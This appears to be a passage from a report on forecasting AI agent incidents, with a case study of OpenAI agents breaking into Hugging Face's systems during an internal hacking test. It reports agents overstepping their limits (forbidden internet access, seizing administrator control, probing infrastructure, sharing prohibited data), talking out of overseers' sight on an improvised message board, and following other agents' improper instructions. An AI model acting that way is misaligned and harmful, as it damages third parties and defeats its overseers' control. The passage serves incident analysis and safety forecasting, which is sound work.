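Exposure is the easiest of these indicators to justify, because if the number of agent tasks triples and nothing else changes, the number of incidents should triple too. Companies can anticipate this growth from their sales and capacity plans. But exposure predicts the number of incidents, not the rate, and other things usually do change. In Mengesha and colleagues' estimates for chatbots and self-harm, exposure alone would have overpredicted the rise in harmful conversations by a factor of about 1.8.

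The unit used to measure the incident rate also matters. A coding agent that works for ten hours has more opportunities to do damage than one that works for ten minutes, but both count as one task. OpenAI suspects that Sol's extra overreach came partly from the model's persistence at the highest reasoning efforts, which OpenAI employees use widely. If customers moved to those settings, the rate per task could rise without any change to the model. A rate per hour of work or per tool call might be steadier.

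User reports are a poor measure of how much use a system gets, but they can reveal failures that no monitor is set up to detect. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. A company that relied only on its monitors would presumably have found many of those later or not at all. Because these incidents had already happened, the figure is evidence that user reports help detect incidents, but not that they help forecast them.

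Like posts on X, reports depend on who notices a problem and bothers to complain. OpenAI tests its models' accuracy on conversations that users have flagged for factual errors, and expects much higher error rates there than in normal use. To find out whether complaints rise before incidents do, a developer could compare each week's complaints per 100,000 conversations with the misbehaviour rate in a random sample several weeks later. It would also need to check whether complaints predict that later rate better than the current misbehaviour rate does.

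### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test of the agents' hacking ability. Such an incident is hard to predict with any indicator based on ordinary use, because the agents were working on unusual tasks with some safeguards switched off, and hundreds of them acted together.

According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, a research model that the company never intended to release drove most of the intrusion. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Sol also took part, but without the protections that customers' versions have.

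Three outside investigators, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, published their own account the same day. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that the test launched tens of thousands of agents meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them used an improvised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face.

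#### The earlier signals

Warnings had appeared for two months. In mid-May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed the message-board activity and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board in the same hacking test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

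On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, then resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand how much the communication mattered. The company now accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

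Other signals were available in the training data, but OpenAI measured them only afterwards. During one training run that contributed to the research model, attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure became more common. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat, but the more serious kind, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply, so monitoring only the total would have missed the increase. This is a clear exception to the fixed ratio, because serious cases became a larger share of the total. OpenAI already knew what to look for when it carried out this review, so a monitor running in May might have seen a weaker pattern.

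#### Could ordinary use have predicted it?

A forecast based on the rate in ordinary use would have been far too low. In the coding replays, Sol received 135 severe flags per 100,000 tasks. If the test had launched 50,000 agents, a number chosen only for illustration, that rate would have predicted about 70 severe actions, but ten times as many agents joined the attack. Even this comparison makes the forecast look better than it should, because the rate comes from Sol and not the research model that did most of the damage, and because most severe flags concern behaviour much less serious than breaking into another company.

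In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure in this kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products. A forecast based on customers' use could therefore be accurate for customers but more than 100 times too low for the test.

No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may have been impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they had more room to reason. The number of persistent agents working for long periods on impossible tasks would have measured exposure better than the total number of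 agents. The test's creators had already warned that some of its tasks might be impossible.

The hardest part to forecast was the way agents recruited one another. Suppose each agent on the board leads, on average, $R$ others to join. If $R$ is below 1, one agent eventually produces a group with an average size of

$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}.$$

The average is 2 when $R$ is 0.5 and 10 when $R$ is 0.9. If $R$ is above 1, the group can keep growing until it runs out of agents to recruit. Doubling the number of agents who could find the board might roughly double $R$, so a larger test could turn a handful of rule-breakers into hundreds even if each agent was no more likely to start trouble. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message.

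A replay of separate tasks can't measure $R$, because each agent works alone. OpenAI has since built a test that measures part of $R$. It places a simulated message board containing improper instructions where a single agent will find it. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of attempts and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI designed the test to provoke this behaviour, so the percentages are not forecasts. The test also leaves out at least one route, since OpenAI has separately noticed communication between agents working for the same user.

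The near misses in May, June and early July were much better warnings than any rate from ordinary use would have been. They involved the same kind of behaviour in the same research environment, and the last two came from the same hacking test. It is harder to tell how well near misses predict serious incidents in general, because we are looking only at ones that came before a serious incident. A large research environment probably produces many alerts that lead to nothing. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing how many comparable alerts it received in the months before July and how many were followed by a serious incident.
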